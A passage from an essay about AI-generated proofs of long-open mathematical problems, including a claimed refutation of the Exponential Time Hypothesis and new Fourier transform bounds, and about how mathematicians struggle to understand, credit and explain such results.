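For the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, this gives 21 problems out of 100, which is consistent with djbinder's count. For six months it gives about a third of a problem, so the recent rate is about ninety times the old one. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its figures, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of ninety.

Ranking by mentions favours old problems with well-known names and problems in large fields. It can also count one achievement twice. For instance, the generalised Riemann hypothesis includes the original, so if both are on a list, proving the generalised version removes both.

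A ranking by importance gives a similar impression. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems in pairs, and a statistical model combined their judgments into a ranked list. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom object to counts of announced solutions in general. Following Tao, they point out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". djbinder's count avoids part of this problem, because the list has 100 problems whether or not anyone tried them. But it does not measure what the solutions cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two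 problems and the other models solved none, though later models may do better.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubted in August that language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced "much more of a flood of results". Such a flood did come within two months. He also rejected the idea that the models are good only at finding counterexamples, and djbinder's figures support him. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The smaller share of counterexamples leaves people with more to absorb, since a reader can sometimes check a counterexample in an afternoon, whereas a general proof often depends on a method that takes much longer to learn.

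### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results have taken far less time to absorb than others. One of the quickest was about 3SAT, the problem with three-part conditions from which OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture starts. With n unknowns, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Researchers had found better methods that take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.39n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some number c greater than 0 such that every method needs at least

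2^(cn)

steps in the worst case. A stronger version allows conditions with more than three parts. It claims that as the conditions get longer, the best possible method gets closer and closer to trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a method that takes roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c, and both versions of the hypothesis are false. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Without C, and with logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2 to the power 10,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on any input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 unknowns and conditions, OpenAI's method does nothing cleverer than try every combination. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

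Anthropic also had a refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), which was on the preprint server Hexagon by 27 October. Hexagon labels papers by how well people understand them, and it labelled this one "some parts".

Within two days, people had simplified the result and found a new use for it. On 28 October Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted their own proofs, both aiming for simplicity instead of the best running time. Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's, which also included a new consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed, a slightly faster way for an ordinary computer to imitate a hypothetical one that always guesses right.

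A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement about AI. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions, turn sketches into formal arguments and help with the writing, but they say the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

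Researchers also had to work out what the refutation meant for results that assumed the hypothesis. These included many proofs that other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned conditional results into theorems, but this refutation removed the support for results that depended on the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true.

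The new method also does not speed up every hard problem. Using it on the travelling salesman problem would first require translating a tour of n cities into 3SAT, which can take about n² variables. Even a substantial reduction from 2^(n²) steps would leave far more than the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP are different fell only slightly, from 97 to 95 per cent.

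### Minimum spanning trees

In another case, people did the explaining before they published. Suppose an engineer wants to connect four towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and the possible links cost

AB 1, BC 2, AC 3, CD 4, BD 5

A simple method is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that would close a loop. This takes AB and BC, skips AC, takes CD, and connects every town for a total of 7. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. Sorting the links of a large network by cost takes longer than just reading them, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

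The best method without random choices was already close to the goal. It missed by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network anyone could build. A method with random choices had no extra factor. Removing the factor without random choices was still a major open problem, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. They could also query the model, which readers of the October papers could not do because OpenAI had not released the model behind those papers.

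This is a promising arrangement. Three specialists chose a problem they cared about and understood the argument before the public saw it. They also benefited, since a paper that settles a decades-old problem brings considerable recognition even if a machine had the main ideas.

### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

The October paper on multiplying large numbers was much harder to absorb, even for David Harvey of the University of New South Wales. It builds on the n log n method that he and Joris van der Hoeven found, which few people understand in every detail. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says he tried to read the new paper and two related ones but soon gave up. He then asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the main paper, did not understand the explanations at first, and kept asking questions. After two weeks of very hard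 work, he had understood only a small fraction of the paper. He thought the result plausible but had not checked most of the details.

Claude seemed to take in the whole paper in a few minutes and could answer fiddly technical questions about it. Harvey therefore wonders whether the writing is bad or just not meant for people, and suggests asking language models to "explain it to me like I'm human". His difficulty is strong evidence for Benzon's argument, although two weeks is not long to spend on a hard research paper.

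Knowing the ingredients helped some readers recognise what they were reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite trick of his, which replaces one geometric space with another object. He learned within days that the trick applies more widely than he had known. Harvey had also recognised his own method, but he still did not quickly understand what the model had added to it.

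The Fourier transform makes it faster to multiply large numbers. The school method for multiplying 1234 by 5678 is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The products add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32 in the seven columns, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. For two numbers with a million digits each, this method takes a trillion small multiplications. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains the standard shortcut, which is to transform both lists of digits, multiply the results entry by entry, and transform back. The middle step takes only about two million multiplications, so most of the work is in the transforms.

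Computing a Fourier transform of N numbers directly takes about N² operations. Since 1965, engineers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N. In October OpenAI shaved a minute power off the logarithm, which according to Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, made the old method no longer the fastest in a "VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November the company released a paper with the full answer for a standard model of computation, about

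N × √(log N)

operations, apart from even smaller factors. It proved both an upper bound (a method this fast exists) and a lower bound (no method is faster). For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The possible saving is therefore at most a factor of four or five, before counting the new method's unknown overheads.

In this model, each operation adds two earlier values, after multiplying each by any constant. A simple relative of the Fourier transform turns four numbers a, b, c and d into

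a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d, a − b − c + d

Computing these one at a time takes 12 operations. Computing a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d first and then combining them takes 8, or 4 × log 4. The fast Fourier transform uses this kind of sharing throughout.

Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, outlines how the new method improves on the FFT. It processes many inputs together and uses a polynomial to predict nearly all the results exactly. It then separately corrects the few failed predictions, whose locations are known beforehand. The proof of the lower bound shows that any small enough circuit would let one split a certain matrix into two simple parts, which is impossible for the Fourier transform. Nobody had proved a similar bound without restricting the circuits, though people had worked on such problems since the 1970s.

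The October method was out of date after seven weeks, before many people had understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, noticed that old questions were getting "straight-up *answered*" when he had expected clues to arrive slowly. The November paper credits constructions by people online, so some people had managed to contribute in between. A blogger rebuilt the paper's Lean proof within a day, but on 1 December Maier knew of no published review of the mathematics by a specialist.

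It can be worth studying a result that a machine will soon replace, rather than waiting for the final answer. Buterin published a long explanation of the October multiplication method on 7 December, knowing that it was no longer the best. He wanted to find out what sort of algorithms AI comes up with, and a superseded one is still useful for that.

On 24 November OpenAI also released a paper on the fastest way to multiply matrices (square tables of numbers). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found a second breakthrough in it that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. It is a lower bound on the size of a circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirms that the Lean proof compiles, and adds a formal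 proof that the bound carries over from OpenAI's unusual networks to ordinary logic circuits. The case fits Benzon's view that people still have to discover what is in the results.

### Cohn on unexplained proofs

Several mathematicians have proposed ways to get more of this reading done. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, borrows the software term "technical debt", which means the extra work that hastily written code creates for whoever changes it later, even if it runs correctly now. A correct proof that nobody understands creates similar work. People can cite the theorem immediately, but to extend it they must first work out the ideas, and this becomes harder if further unexplained proofs depend on it.

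Cohn says AI often produces "math slop", which may be correct and even contain important new ideas but is exceptionally unpleasant to read. To show what can happen to unexplained work, he cites the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki, who published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Mathematicians have never been able to follow the proof fully, and Cohn argues that even if it is right, it has not had the impact one would hope for.

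He contrasts this with a problem he had worked on for years, the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska solved it in 2016, and Cohn says her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to. Within about a week, the two of them and three colleagues had used her ideas to solve the problem in 24 dimensions. Mathematicians can absorb a proof quickly when it is short and its ideas are clear.

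The debt metaphor is imperfect because the need to explain a result can lapse. Nobody needs to explain the October Fourier method to use the November one. It also matters a great deal who does the explaining. The companies produce the unexplained proofs, but mathematicians do most of the explaining, and Cohn notes that their colleagues give them less credit for it than for discoveries.

### Credit for explanations, and jobs for going back

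Sanderson wants to change how credit is given. His "motivated explanation" shows how someone would have thought of an idea. A proof can begin with a definition, but in a motivated explanation the definition comes only after the problem that makes it necessary. For example, a textbook may define prime numbers to exclude 1. A motivated explanation can start with a mistake, such as counting 1 as prime, then show that this allows extra factorisations such as 6 = 1 × 2 × 3, and only then exclude 1.

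Sanderson admits that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He offers a rougher test, which is whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. This would help a committee, but it tests how natural a story seems, and a writer can invent a natural story that misses what makes the proof work. An expert would therefore have to judge the explanation as well.

At present, the people most free to spend time explaining mathematics are those who no longer need credit. Gowers edited *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject, and estimates that it took half his working time for about five years. He said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do it. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal to feel free to do such work.

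Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, concentrates on what mathematicians control. They can do little about the behaviour of trillion-dollar companies, but they decide whom to hire, what to publish and how to train students. He wants them to hire people who return to "finished" subjects and find the paths that the AI proofs skipped.

Calegari's precedent is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though one case remained open for another two decades. Calegari regards the result as a huge success that was also a failure, because most mathematicians lost interest once the famous problem was solved. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a revised proof, and ten volumes of it appeared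 between 1994 and 2023.

The classification supports Benzon's forecast better than any AI result yet can, because people wrote all of it and still took decades to put it in order. It also shows how hard Calegari's remedy will be to carry out. A few devoted people did the rewriting, but interest in the subject never fully recovered. A hiring committee would have to choose such people over candidates with newer, more exciting results, when such results are far more common than before.

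### If AI writes the explanations

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, sees a danger in plans of this kind. He thinks it unwise to reward exposition, developing theories and asking questions on the grounds that AI is arguably still weak at them, because AI systems improve much faster than universities change. By the time universities have learned to give credit for explanations, machines may be writing excellent ones, and credit for explanations would then have the same problem that credit for proofs has now.

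It is hard to judge how soon that might happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's chapter list for his interview with Sanderson includes the claim that good writing requires a "theory of mind that AI still lacks", meaning a sense of what the reader is thinking. But Harvey's experience suggests that a model can already explain a proof quite well to a reader who keeps asking questions, even when the written paper is almost unreadable.

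Litt's own answer is to protect the aims of mathematics rather than any particular product. He sees those aims as producing and understanding good mathematics, and producing good mathematicians. He wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations, and students' visits to professors. These still serve their purpose when a machine writes a better paper, because they exist to change what the participants understand.

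However, they are much harder to measure than papers. If a well-written thesis no longer shows that its author understands the subject, a university has to find out another way, perhaps by questioning the student at length. That takes experts' time, which someone has to pay for. Litt believes there will be more need for human mathematicians than ever if people value human understanding, but it is uncertain whether governments and universities value it enough to pay for it.

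Better explanations from AI would remove some of the difficulty, but probably not all of it. Cohn argues that however good the teacher is, people learn deeply only by questioning ideas and rebuilding them for themselves. Harvey was doing this when he questioned Claude, and it was slow even with a patient tutor.
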